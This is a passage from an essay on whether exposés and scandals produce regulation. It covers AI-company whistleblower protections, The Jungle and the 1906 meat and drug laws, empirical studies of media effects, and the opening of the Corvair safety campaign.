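Another difficulty, which Alexander does not raise, is that disclosure works best where there are rules to break. In June 2024 current and former employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. Like Bullock and Arnold, they objected to laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking, since many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI). Beri and Baker are enthusiastic about whistleblower programmes, but mainly because such programmes make other regulations more effective by uncovering breaches. They recommend rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the penalty the company pays, so reporting conduct that no rule forbids would earn no reward.

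California's SB 53 sets some rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Employees can now report a company that makes false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch object that companies must report a general assessment of these risks but need not give specifics or act on a risk before it does harm. That leaves a small group of employees to report the specifics. Koch's organisation surveyed staff at frontier AI companies, and no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

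Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* treats the lack of federal rules as a reason to protect insiders, because they may be the only people left who can expose the risks. That is a good reason to want their reports, but it does not explain how anyone could act on them.

Dana Gold, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, was more pessimistic. In the week of the open letter, she told TechTarget, "I fear it will take a catastrophe" to bring about greater oversight and stronger protection for people who speak out in the technology industry. She also praised the employees for trying to prevent such a catastrophe. SB 53 has since given some of them protection in California without a catastrophe happening first.

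### Where the three views disagree

The substitution, preparation and casualties views give different answers to five questions:

- Does a revelation cause a law, or only bring it forward? The preparation view depends on showing that the law was coming anyway, and roughly when.
- Does there have to be a victim? The casualties view requires deaths or obvious damage. On the substitution view a culprit may be enough. Some exposés concern products that are already killing people, and either side can claim those.
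- Do scandals change the rules, or only punish the people who broke them? A fine or a prison sentence can satisfy the public and leave the next company free to do the same thing.
- Does a scandal need a bill that somebody has already drafted? The dispute is over how much preparation a reform needs, and whether a good draft would have passed without the scandal.
- Can anyone expose a harm that has not happened yet? A reporter can prove that a company hid a warning, but not that the warning was right.

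## Did The Jungle cause the 1906 food laws?

*The Jungle* has a good claim to have caused the Meat Inspection Act and a much weaker claim to have caused the Pure Food and Drugs Act, though popular histories tend to credit it with both. President Roosevelt signed the two laws on 30 June 1906. The first extended federal inspection from the slaughtering of animals to the making of sausages and canned meat. The second banned adulterated or falsely labelled food and medicine from trade between the states, and the Senate passed it five days after the book went on sale. Whether a revelation causes a law or only brings it forward depends on what would have happened without it.

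### From a serial to a statute

Upton Sinclair was a 26-year-old socialist when he went to Chicago in the autumn of 1904. The editor of *Appeal to Reason*, a socialist newspaper, had advanced him $500 for a novel about modern wage labour, and Sinclair chose to write about the packinghouse workers, who had just lost a strike. His hero is a Lithuanian immigrant who loses his job, his home and most of his family before he discovers socialism. According to Klein's *How Upton Sinclair's 'The Jungle' Led to US Food Safety Reforms* (2023), the newspaper ran the story from February to November 1905, but it reached a limited audience. Doubleday, Page & Company published a shortened version on 16 February 1906, and it sold more than 150,000 copies in its first year.

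Federal inspectors already worked in the big packinghouses, but under an 1891 law they examined only the animals, around the time of slaughter. Sinclair accused them of taking bribes to pass diseased animals. Roosevelt, who had an advance copy of the novel, asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate Sinclair's charges, although the department itself ran the inspections. Its committee visited 21 plants in March. As Wade recounts in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* (1991), the committee found good, fair and bad conditions, often in the same plant, and Roosevelt complained that he had not got "clear, definite answers". He kept the department's findings to himself and sent two outsiders to Chicago: Charles Neill, the federal commissioner of labor, and James Reynolds, a lawyer and social reformer.

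Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana, who had also read the novel, began drafting a bill in early May. It extended inspection to prepared meat, let the department set sanitary rules for the plants, required dates on cans and made the packers pay for inspection. He attached it to the department's annual funding bill, and the Senate passed it on 25 May without a dissenting vote, according to EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* (2021).

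The House of Representatives was less willing. James Wadsworth, a New York stock raiser who chaired its Agriculture Committee, wanted taxpayers to pay for the inspection and opposed putting dates on the cans. Roosevelt threatened to publish what Neill and Reynolds had found unless the House supported him. The two men had told him a good deal but had not written a report. Wade says they wrote one only on Roosevelt's orders, over the first weekend of June. Sinclair grew impatient and gave *The New York Times* his own version of their findings. Roosevelt asked Sinclair's publisher to send him home and "let me run the country for a change".

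On 4 June Roosevelt sent the report to Congress. Canned meat carried labels saying that the contents had passed government inspection, and his covering message made another threat, to forbid those labels unless Congress extended inspection to every stage of preparation. Eight Chicago packers issued a joint denial that night, which The Houston Post (1906) printed next to the report's charges. On 14 June Roosevelt was still unhappy with Wadsworth's version and wrote to him that "the more closely I investigate your proposed substitute the worse I find it". The Leavenworth Times (1906) published the letter. Wadsworth replied that the packers themselves had insisted on a rigid law. The House passed a compromise on 19 June, Beveridge and his allies reluctantly accepted it, and Roosevelt signed it on 30 June.

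The packers won both disputed points. The government would pay for inspection, and cans would carry no dates. Roosevelt had wanted a fee of no more than eight cents on each animal because he thought Congress could easily underfund inspection once the public lost interest, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. But Congress initially provided $3 million a year, compared with a previous peak of $800,000. The reformers kept the sanitary rules, the inspection of prepared meat and some limits on the courts' power to overrule inspectors.

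Sinclair got very little of what he wanted. He wrote that October that he had aimed "at the public's heart", and "by accident I hit it in the stomach" (quoted in the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Upton Sinclair*). The packinghouse workers now had cleaner uniforms, but their homes and living conditions were no better, and companies dismissed those who fell ill. Still, Sinclair was not completely surprised by the public's reaction. Wade found that in September 1905 he had promised another prospective publisher that the "spoiled meat sensations" would make the book a success.

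### What the inspectors confirmed

The packers could dismiss a novel as fiction, so much depended on what Neill and Reynolds found. In *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (1906), Reynolds and Neill wrote that they had rejected most of the affidavits offered to them and stated as fact only what they had checked in person. They saw workers shovel meat off dirty wooden floors that other workers spat on. They saw a freshly cleaned hog fall from its rail and slide partway into a men's privy, and two employees then hung it up with the other carcasses without washing it. In one well-known plant they found a heap of dry meat scraps mixed with pigskin and bits of rope, which the man in charge told them would become "potted ham". Such canned products left the plants with a label that mentioned government inspection and added "Quality guaranteed", although the inspectors did not know what was in the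 can.

Neill and Reynolds did not confirm the most famous horrors in *The Jungle*. They did not mention rats, had nothing yet to report about chemicals, and described the handling of fresh carcasses as fairly sanitary. Reynolds told Wadsworth's committee that they had tried to verify some of Sinclair's statements and had "found it impossible to do so". The Department of Agriculture's committee went further and called the story of poisoned rats in the meat hoppers a deliberate misrepresentation. According to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024), it also found that a man had fallen into a cooking vat once, and that other workers had recovered the body. Later retellings still attribute some of the horrors to Neill and Reynolds's findings. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Pure Food and Drug Act* credits them with discovering gnawing rats and meat treated with formaldehyde.

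Sinclair's research was thinner than he later claimed. He told an interviewer in 1906 that he had been inside the plants three times, once on an ordinary guided tour, and that he knew about the fertiliser works from a man he had met in a bar. Wade traces some of the novel's gruesome deaths to a socialist pamphlet that gave no evidence for them. Roosevelt wrote privately to the journalist William Allen White that Sinclair had been of "service to us" but that "three-fourths of the things he said were absolute falsehoods".

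None of these judges was impartial. The department had its own inspectors to defend, and Roosevelt detested Sinclair's politics. The packers complained that Neill and Reynolds had never worked around slaughterhouses and mistook ordinary gore for filth. Inexperience may explain some of the two men's disgust, but it doesn't explain the hog in the privy, and Klein notes that the packers had known about the visit in advance. Fewer facts hold up than the novel presented, but they were enough for Congress. It helped that two men could verify them by walking through the buildings for two and a half weeks.

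Neill and Reynolds did not show that the meat had killed anyone, which counts against the casualties view. But many Americans already believed that Chicago meat had killed people. After the war with Spain in 1898, an American general blamed "embalmed beef" from Chicago for sickness among his troops. Two official inquiries rejected the charge, and the investigations pointed mainly to contaminated drinking water, but the accusation persisted. Sinclair repeated it in *The Jungle*, claiming that the beef had killed several times as many soldiers as Spanish bullets had. Readers sickened by the novel may therefore have thought that the meat it described had already killed people.

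### What the packers stood to gain

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large packers had wanted federal inspection since the 1880s, rather than having it forced on them by a novelist. In that decade Italy, France, Germany and other countries banned American pork on health grounds. Newman estimates that the bans cut American meat exports by about half, from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later. The 1891 inspection law reassured European governments, and most of them lifted their bans. By 1904 federal inspectors were examining 73 per cent of the animals that the big packers slaughtered, while many small competitors escaped both inspection and the cost of condemned carcasses. Stricter inspection would remove the small packers' advantage. At the House hearings in June the packers' spokesman said that they were "now and have always been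 in favor of the extension of the inspection". The financier George Perkins wrote to J. P. Morgan that the law would practically give the packers "a government certificate for their goods".

Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1992) traces the 1891 law partly to the packers' opponents, local slaughterhouses that could not compete with cheap refrigerated beef and farmers who feared the packers' power over cattle prices. The big packers supported the law too, because it opened foreign markets. We can't infer from these motives who wanted a new law in 1906.

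Newman, an economist and a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, has looked at that question more closely than Kolko did. He agrees that the packers profited from the 1906 law but finds no sign that they sought it. Beveridge's bill threatened them with a new fee and sanitary rules written by others. William Lorimer, a Chicago congressman and one of their closest allies, promised that the House committee would never approve it, "not if Little Willie can help it". The packers praised the law only after their allies had rewritten it. This was still a kind of capture, though the bill started as an attack on the industry.

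Kolko's chronology is also weak, because Roosevelt was pursuing the matter before there was a bill. Kolko held that Roosevelt took no action when the novel appeared, and became involved only because of the controversy after Beveridge produced a bill in May. But Roosevelt's *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles Patrick Neill* (1906), dated 16 April, asks Neill to compare an earlier report with his own investigation.

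Between March and June, Americans bought less meat, Germany and France banned American meat products, and Britain stopped importing American canned meat. Deborah Blum, who has written a history of the pure food campaign, told Klein that the packers went back to Congress and agreed to the law after they started losing contracts. Kolko's evidence fits this account quite well. The packers had always valued inspection because it reassured buyers. Now a bestselling novel had alarmed those buyers, and the president was threatening to remove the labels that reassured them. The packers could accept a law because of their interest in exports, but they needed one that summer mostly because of the book.

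It is less clear how much the packers gained from the law afterwards. Newman reports that the number of meatpackers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, partly because the department would not send inspectors to firms it thought too small to justify the expense, and those firms had to stop selling to other states. Profits at Armour & Co., one of the largest packers, rose from 6 per cent of its net worth to more than 9 per cent over the same years. Meat exports, however, fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914. Newman blames *The Jungle* for this, although other things probably contributed over those eight years. In any case, a gain after the law passed is poor evidence that the packers planned it.

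### The Pure Food and Drugs Act

The Pure Food and Drugs Act has a much longer history. The first general food bill reached Congress in 1879, and by 1906 members had introduced some 160 bills on food and drugs. Eight of them, all narrow, had become law. Law and Libecap found that trade quarrels, including the one over baking powder, lay behind the failures. In 1892 a bill passed the Senate with strong support from corn and hog farmers, who were fighting manufacturers that mixed cottonseed oil into lard. The cottonseed interests defeated it in the House. Distillers of straight whiskey later wanted labels that would expose the cheaper blended kind, and the blenders organised to stop them. The makers of patent medicines, which were sold directly to the public, opposed federal control over their claims. Many newspapers took their side because they depended on patent medicine advertising.

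Harvey Wiley, who ran the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, kept the campaign for a federal food law going. From 1902 he fed borax and other preservatives to a dozen young volunteers, who became known as the "poison squad", and recorded the effects on their digestion. He also spoke regularly to women's clubs.

The exposé that moved this bill was a series on patent medicines by the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams, which ran in *Collier's Weekly* from October 1905 to February 1906. Many of the medicines contained alcohol, opiates or cocaine without the buyer's knowledge. Wiley helped Adams gather material. The American Medical Association reprinted the articles for doctors, who lobbied Congress, and women's groups sent in petitions. Roosevelt asked for a law on 5 December 1905. Nelson Aldrich, the senator who had led the resistance, then allowed a vote, and on 21 February 1906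 the Senate passed the bill by 63 to 4. Some senators may have seen *The Jungle* as a serial or in newspaper excerpts, but few can have heard much about it from voters by then.

Law and Libecap compared this vote with one in March 1903, when the Senate decided whether to take up a similar bill. In 1903 senators were less likely to vote yes if they came from states with a large patent-medicine industry or from the three states that made blended whiskey. After Adams's articles, neither industry had a statistically detectable effect. Senators were now significantly more likely to vote yes if their states had a strong Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which objected to the alcohol in patent medicines. The straight-whiskey industry still helped the bill as much as before, and the medical profession's influence became detectable for the first time. Industry interests therefore still explained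 some of the votes, but the influence of the industries opposed to the bill had faded, as one would expect if the articles had made opposition embarrassing.

However, two votes are weak evidence. The estimated effect of the patent-medicine industry shrank from −0.73 to −0.20, but the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, were 0.31 and 0.22, so the change could easily be chance. Only four senators voted no in 1906, yet Law and Libecap count 71 per cent of senators as voting yes, so most of the rest must not have voted. Some may have stayed away to avoid offending an industry, and others may have been ill. Law and Libecap also found that Republicans had become more likely to support the bill, and they link this to Roosevelt's efforts after *The Jungle* came out. The dates make that very unlikely, although his request in December might have had the same effect.

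*The Jungle* may have made more difference in the House. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker, kept the food and drugs bill off the calendar, and by early March the bill looked dead. He let it out of the Rules Committee on 20 June, the day after the House passed the meat compromise, and the House passed it by 241 to 17 three days later. EBSCO attributes his change of mind to public pressure over the meat bill.

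The new law largely failed to control the medicines that had angered people most. Wiley's bureau found it very hard to win cases over false claims of a cure, and a 1912 amendment made winning harder by requiring proof of fraud. Law and Libecap conclude that the act never successfully regulated the patent-medicine industry. Congress did not replace the act until 1938.

### If Sinclair had not written the book

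The Pure Food and Drugs Act could plausibly have passed in 1906 without *The Jungle*, though Cannon would have needed some other reason to release the bill that summer. The House had passed a similar bill in December 1902, the Senate and the president were now in favour, and 241 members voted yes as soon as they could. Kolko thought the opposition too weak to change the outcome, but it had held up the legislation for three years, and without the excitement over meat it might have held out for another session or two. The preparation view fits this law well, at least as far as the novel is concerned. Adams's articles are harder to discount, because Aldrich gave way only after they had begun to appear.

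Without *The Jungle*, the Meat Inspection Act would have been less likely to pass. Beveridge only started drafting it in May, when the novel had been a sensation for weeks, so somebody else would have had to put sanitary conditions on the agenda. The large packers might have asked for a stricter law to burden their small rivals, but Newman found no evidence that they were doing so. Roosevelt disliked the packers, but when a court threw out his government's antitrust case against them in March 1906, he responded by asking Congress to change the rules on witness immunity, which did not concern sanitation.

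Another exposé might not have had the same effect as *The Jungle*, because two had just failed. Adolphe Smith, an English socialist, attacked the packinghouses in the medical journal *The Lancet* in January 1905, and *Success Magazine* published an article on diseased meat that April. Kolko notes that neither caused an outcry, since the public was more concerned about monopoly in the meat trade. Sinclair had toured a plant with Smith and received his articles while writing, so some of the material that failed in *The Lancet* later succeeded in the novel. Dyck and colleagues would roughly expect this, since people read novels for pleasure. Doubleday's publicity also helped. The firm encouraged newspapers to print excerpts before the book came out and commissioned three supporting articles for its own magazine.

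*Corruption and Reform* (Libecap and Law, 2003) makes the same argument about the timing of the meat law. Without the novel, the law could have come much later. The export trade would probably have led to wider inspection eventually, perhaps after another foreign ban, but it is hard to see how that would have happened by June 1906.

Beveridge and the department wrote the meat bill in about three weeks, without an old draft to work from. They could write it that quickly because federal inspectors had been working in the packinghouses for fifteen years, and the bill mostly extended what those inspectors were allowed to look at. Without that inspection service, Congress would first have had to settle whether federal inspectors belonged in a slaughterhouse at all.

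## Does press coverage change opinions, votes and laws?

Law and Libecap compared two Senate votes on one kind of bill, which is too little to show whether exposés usually change what legislators do. Other researchers have gathered far more evidence, but most of it covers only one or two of the steps between an exposé and a law. For the clerk's memos to produce a law on valves, people would have to notice the story and talk about it, and enough of them would have to want a rule. Enough legislators would then have to vote differently as a result for the law to pass.

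### From a story to a conversation

Newspapers influence what people talk about, but editors also print what people are already talking about, so it is hard to tell which came first. Researchers could separate the two effects by deciding at random when a story appears, but editors rarely let outsiders do that. In a talk on the problem, King (2018) listed some substitutes researchers have used, such as comparing towns that got Fox News early with towns that got it later, or homes within reach of a new television tower with homes where a hill blocked the signal.

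King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a randomised experiment with 48 American news outlets, most of them small. Groups of these outlets published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers had chosen at random. The researchers then counted Twitter posts about the same broad area of policy. The articles led to 13,166 additional posts over the following week, equal to 62.7 per cent of an ordinary day's discussion. That is an increase of about 9 per cent over the week, which is still large for a few small outlets.

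Because the dates were random, this is the best evidence that coverage itself gets people talking. But the researchers did not set out to publish scandals, and the result concerns how much people said about a subject, not what they wanted the government to do about it.

### From reading to wanting a rule

*Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, reports a survey experiment on whether news of bank scandals changes opinions about regulation. In early 2020, the researchers gave each of 17,474 people in six countries one randomly chosen news article. Some articles described a real scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its own customers. The control group read routine business news about a company such as Office Depot. Everyone then rated six statements about regulation, including one that bank executives who take excessive risks with jobs and the economy should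 go to prison.

Of the five versions of the scandal article, one gave only the facts, two added the reaction of a left-wing or a right-wing party, one blamed the banks' hold over their regulators, and one followed a particular victim. All five increased support for regulation slightly, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. For comparison, before reading anything, people who trusted banks one point less on a nine-point scale supported regulation by 0.16 points more. An upbeat article about the bank's chief executive had no detectable effect.

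The results for individual countries were less consistent. The scandal articles had a clear effect in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. When the researchers repeated the experiment a few months later with different scandals, the overall effect fell to 0.06 and was clear only in Australia, France and the United Kingdom. Only Australia and France therefore showed a clear effect both times. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the second American result to the intense election campaign of September 2020, and the Swiss results to an unusual degree of trust in banks. These explanations may be right, but the researchers had not predicted the differences between countries, many of which could be due to chance.

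In 2023 Culpepper and colleagues turned to technology companies and found larger effects. They surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and about ten days later had some of them read about the Cambridge Analytica scandal while others read business news. The scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom, again on a five-point scale. The researchers had expected no effect in the United States, because the big technology companies are based there.

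The article had a bigger effect on salience, meaning how important people said the issue was to them personally. Salience rose by 0.44 points across the four countries, which matters if, as Stigler thought, politicians can ignore weakly held preferences. It rose most among the sort of people who usually stay out of such disputes, those who had started with less trust in government and less belief that they could influence big business.

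Centrists and conservatives responded about as much as progressives. Among those who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 per cent for centrists and conservatives, and from 53 to 63 per cent for progressives. These figures compare readers with their earlier answers and do not subtract any change in the control group, so they may overstate the article's effect.

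Anger rose by 1.58 points, and a statistical analysis attributed more than 99 per cent of the article's effect to that rise. That figure deserves some caution because the researchers could randomly assign who read the article but not who got angry, and people who anger easily may differ in other ways. The article moved people who had not been angry at technology companies beforehand by 0.32 points, and those who had by 0.13. The researchers conclude that scandals create anger and do not merely stir up people who are already angry. However, the people who were already angry may also have wanted strict regulation beforehand, which would have left them little room to move on the scale.

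The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, and Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected readers separately from the original scandal. The clerk's editor would want to know whether readers will be angrier that the managers ignored the valve or that nobody punished them for it.

In both experiments, people answered questions soon after reading an article they had been given, which many would have skipped at home. Neither paper reports how long the change in opinion lasted, and if Downs was right about how quickly the public loses interest, it might not last until a vote. In the technology experiment, people also said whether they would sign a petition, join a protest or contact their representative, but nobody checked whether they did. Readers of the scandal article were clearly more willing to do these things in Germany and the United States,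 but not in France or the United Kingdom.

### From magazines to votes in Congress

Dyck and colleagues studied congressional votes from 1902 to 1917, before national broadcasting, when people learned of an exposé mainly by buying the magazine. They chose this period because a modern television investigation reaches nearly everybody at once, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. They collected 40 final votes in the House of Representatives and 34 in the Senate on domestic regulation, including food, railways and child labour. They counted a subject as exposed if the well-known muckraking articles had covered it, which was true of 23 of the House votes and 28 of the Senate votes.

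Dyck and colleagues measured how far legislators departed from their usual position, because they did not want to judge which side of each bill served the public. Political scientists had already placed every member of Congress on a left-to-right scale based on their whole voting record. For each bill, Dyck and colleagues gave a member the average position of everyone who voted the same way. If 40 Democrats stand at −0.19 and 60 Republicans at 0.27, and 11 Republicans join all the Democrats in voting yes, the average position of the yes voters is −0.09. Each of those 11 Republicans then scores −0.09 on this bill, while the Republicans who voted no score 0.27.

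The regression compares each member's score on a bill with the same member's average over all the bills. It tests whether members moved further left on exposed subjects and, more importantly, whether this shift was larger in districts that bought more copies of *McClure's*, one of the leading muckraking magazines. Sales averaged 1,332 copies per district but ranged from 90 in part of North Dakota to more than 11,000 in one Californian district.

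Members voted slightly further left on exposed subjects, though this alone could simply mean that those bills appealed to everybody. But every additional thousand copies of *McClure's* was associated with an extra leftward shift of 0.022 on exposed subjects, and the result held when Dyck and colleagues controlled for anything peculiar to a particular bill. The effect was modest, since a typical difference in circulation moved votes by about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. Dyck and colleagues call it large because the same shift equals 79 per cent of the average score, but that average was only 0.032, so even a small shift is a large percentage of it.

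The circulation figures are also a weakness. They come from a list that *McClure's* published in 1917, about three years after it moved away from investigative work, so they are only a rough guide to who was reading exposés in 1906. And more than a third of the votes on exposed subjects concerned tariffs, such as the duties on wool and cotton, rather than safety.

A more basic problem is that readers choose their magazines. A district where people already hated the railway companies would probably buy more copies of *McClure's* and also elect a congressman who voted against the railways. Sales and anti-railway votes would then rise together even if nobody had learned anything from the magazine. Dyck and colleagues accept that their House results cannot rule this out, so they ran two further tests.

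The first test used "The Treason of the Senate", a series that the novelist David Graham Phillips wrote for *Cosmopolitan* in 1906. Phillips named 21 senators, 18 of them Republicans, and accused them of serving business interests. The named senators then moved left in their voting, relative to their colleagues, by 0.09 to 0.10. Voters' long-standing opinions cannot easily explain why these senators in particular changed after 1906. But only four of the 34 Senate votes in the test took place before 1907, so there is little evidence of how the named senators voted earlier.

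The second test used Senate votes on a constitutional amendment to let voters elect US senators, whom state legislatures then chose. The Senate rejected the idea in 1902 and approved a very similar amendment in 1911, and Phillips's series appeared between the two votes. In 1902, senators from states where *Cosmopolitan* sold well were no more likely than others to vote yes, which suggests that the magazine wasn't simply selling well in states that already favoured direct election. By 1911 they were more likely to vote yes, and an increase in circulation of about five copies per thousand inhabitants (one standard deviation) made it 14 percentage points more likely that a seat had switched from no to yes. Among senators who voted both times the figure was 31 points, though there were only 20 of them.

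*McClure's* sold in much the same states as *Cosmopolitan* but did not publish the series, so its circulation served as a further check. Controlling for it left the *Cosmopolitan* effect intact. But the two magazines' sales were so closely matched that their effects are hard to separate with fewer than a hundred senators.

These results make it unlikely that fixed opinions explain everything, but opinions could still have changed for other reasons between 1902 and 1911 in states where *Cosmopolitan* was popular. Dyck and colleagues account for the schemes that 20 states had set up by 1911 to let voters choose senators, but those schemes were probably only one sign of a wider change in politics. The circulation figures date from 1915, so that change may partly explain the high sales.

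According to a footnote, the senators whom Phillips named did not move further left in states where *Cosmopolitan* sold more copies, as would be expected if they feared the magazine's readers at home. They may have feared for their reputations in Washington instead, or readers may have mattered less to them because state legislatures chose senators at the time.

### From scandals to laws

Changing votes does not always pass a bill. In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017) directly compared the dates of scandals and new rules in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They used newspapers, histories and collections of laws to identify 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations. They covered misleading accounts and related misconduct, such as insider trading and bribery, but excluded political scandals and general financial crises. Of the scandals, 888 were about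 accounting in the strict sense.

The study counted a scandal only if it caused a public outcry and also hurt people outside the company, for example through a fall in the share price. A scandal did not have to involve a death, but it had to have already harmed someone, so the study would have excluded a leak about a valve that had not yet failed. The results are therefore of limited use in deciding between the substitution and casualties views.

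Hail and colleagues found that a country's scandals in the previous three years helped, to a limited extent, to predict a new regulation there, after allowing for how much the country had been regulating anyway. The chance of a new regulation in a given year was 16 per cent if none of the three previous years had a scandal, and 22 per cent if all three did.

The link from regulation to scandal was stronger than the reverse. New regulations in all three previous years raised the chance of a scandal from 21 to 35 per cent. One explanation is that managers move their misconduct to areas the new rules do not cover. Another is that a new rule turns a tolerated practice into an offence. In the 1970s, for instance, investigators found that American companies had been bribing foreign officials, including a Japanese prime minister. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977,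 which helped to uncover more scandals. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought more than 50 cases under it within 20 years.

The evidence that scandals come first is fairly fragile. Hail and colleagues found this pattern in 14 of the 26 countries when they analysed each one separately. They did not find it before 1946 or after 1970, although scandals after 1970 were so frequent that few years without one were left for comparison. The United Kingdom had only six such years between 1970 and 2015. When the researchers looked only at accounting scandals and accounting rules, the link disappeared once they allowed for national income and inflation. Even a reliable sequence would show only that scandals help to forecast regulation. Both might have a common cause, such as growing stock markets that tempt more managers to cheat and give more voters a reason to want protection.

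### Between opinion and votes

All of this seems to fit what researchers on investigative journalism call the Mobilization Model, the familiar account in which a story angers the public and the public then forces officials to act. For *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991), Protess, Cook and colleagues followed six American investigations from the reporters' first work to the eventual results and interviewed more than 800 journalists. They found that reporters often work with the officials people imagine to be their opponents, and that the two groups together set the agenda for reform. According to Sources' review of the book, they used the six cases to test the Mobilization Model and ended by arguing for a revised one.

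Suppose the clerk's editor shows the memos to the chairman of a legislative committee a month before she prints them. He schedules a hearing for the week of publication and has the union official's old draft ready to introduce. The editor can report that her story got results, and the chairman looks quick to respond. A law may follow, but the public will have had almost no part in it, because the editor and the chairman arranged most of it before the story came out. Six investigations cannot show how common this is, but they show that a law can follow a story by more than one route.

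The evidence covers the following parts of the chain:

| Study | Starting point | Last thing measured |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | News articles | Discussion on Twitter |
| Culpepper and colleagues, on banks | Scandal articles | Support for regulation |
| Culpepper and colleagues, on technology | A scandal article | Support, salience and willingness to act |
| Dyck and colleagues | Exposés and magazine sales | Votes in Congress |
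| Hail and colleagues | Reported scandals | New regulations |
| Protess and colleagues | Six investigations | Effects on the policy agenda |

None of these researchers measured whether changes in public opinion changed legislators' votes. The survey experiments measured only what readers wanted. Dyck and colleagues had data on magazine sales and votes, but not on readers' opinions, because there were no opinion polls in 1906. A senator who changed his vote may have been responding to angry constituents, to colleagues who had read the same article, or to the risk of being named in the next one.

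Culpepper and colleagues rely on other research, which has found that government policy tends to follow changes in public opinion. That research gives some reason to expect legislators to respond to a scandal that changed many voters' opinions for a long time, but much less reason to expect them to respond to a change of a tenth of a point, measured just after people had finished reading.

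## Must people already be dying? Unsafe at Any Speed and car safety

Neill and Reynolds never showed that Chicago meat had killed anyone. By contrast, everyone agreed that people were dying in American cars, but they disagreed about the cause. About 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). That is about 134 a day, as many as might die in the crash of a full airliner. The federal government already set safety rules for airliners, trains and ships, but it left cars to the states, more than half of which had no laws on vehicle inspection.

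The total number of road deaths was already public. Sports Illustrated's *The Safety Enigma* (1962) had described a "hardening conviction" in many parts of government that more had to be done. The deaths were not a disaster in Birkland's sense, because they happened a few at a time all over the country and the next day's toll surprised nobody. When the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965, he wanted to change who got the blame for them.

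### From drivers to design

Manufacturers had long said that drivers and roads caused accidents, and the states had accepted this. Safety groups often blamed "the nut behind the wheel", as Weingroff recounts in *A Moment in Time* (2021). Nader accused these groups of taking money from car makers and insurers, for whom lecturing drivers was a cheap alternative to safer vehicles. Even the federal research that Sports Illustrated described in 1962 was about drivers. Ford had advertised a car with many safety features in 1956, but it sold badly, and the industry stopped mentioning safety in its advertisements.

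Nader divided a crash into two events. First the car hits something, and then the people in it are thrown against its interior. A careless driver may cause the first, but the manufacturer determines what the occupants hit in the second. Nader told a Senate subcommittee that cars should protect people even when the driver was drunk or looking out of the window, because engineers can redesign a car but nobody can make every driver behave perfectly.

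Others had helped develop much of this argument. In April 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, published "Epidemic on the Highways", an article in which he stressed that engineers already knew how to make cars safer. Nader made a similar case in *The Nation* the same month, and in 1964 Moynihan hired him as a part-time consultant at $50 a day. Researchers at the federal Bureau of Public Roads had found that most accidents involved ordinary, responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability. Nader praised the researchers in his testimony and concluded that the remedy was better engineering rather than reprimands for drivers.

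Nader also needed a culprit, so he devoted his first chapter to the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined car made by General Motors (GM), and called the 1960–1963 models a "one-car accident". Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* explains the fault. Each rear wheel sat at a right angle to its own half of the axle, which pivoted only at the inner end, so the wheel tilted whenever that half swung up or down. In a fast turn, the outer wheel could tuck under the car. The sideways force then lifted the car's weight off that wheel, and the tyre suddenly lost its grip.

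Jerry Titus, a racing driver and journalist, had published this analysis in a car magazine in 1960. He wrote for enthusiasts, much as Adolphe Smith had written about slaughterhouses for readers of *The Lancet*, and he treated the fault as an engineering puzzle, while Nader saw it as GM's choice. Chevrolet had offered an optional suspension kit that greatly reduced the problem on the 1962 and 1963 models, but it improved the standard design only in 1964. In Nader's account, GM had behaved much like the managers with the sticking valve.

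### The detectives

Ribicoff, by then a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had started hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before the book came out. His subcommittee used Nader as an unpaid adviser while he was still writing it. At first the book sold steadily but not spectacularly.

GM then gave the public a much simpler story by investigating Nader himself. According to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*, owners and others had filed more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair by the time Nader wrote, and his charges angered some of the company's executives. GM hired a law firm, which paid a private detective, Vincent Gillen, $6,700. Gillen told his agents to find out about Nader's politics, friends, drinking and sex life. They questioned almost 60 of his friends and relatives, pretending to be asking for a prospective employer. Because Nader's parents came from Lebanon,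 the agents also looked for signs that he was antisemitic.

In February 1966, around the time Nader testified, detectives followed him into a Senate office building, where guards made them leave. Jerome Sonosky, the subcommittee's staff director, told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." On 9 March GM admitted to what it called a routine investigation of Nader. Its president, James Roche, testified to the subcommittee on 22 March in a six-hour televised hearing. He maintained that the company had hired the detectives without his knowledge, but said, "I want to apologize here and now." Time reported that he returned to the witness chair at the end to promise that GM would not investigate its critics again.

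The book became a bestseller. Nader sued GM for invading his privacy, and the company settled in 1970 for $425,000. He pledged to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring GM.

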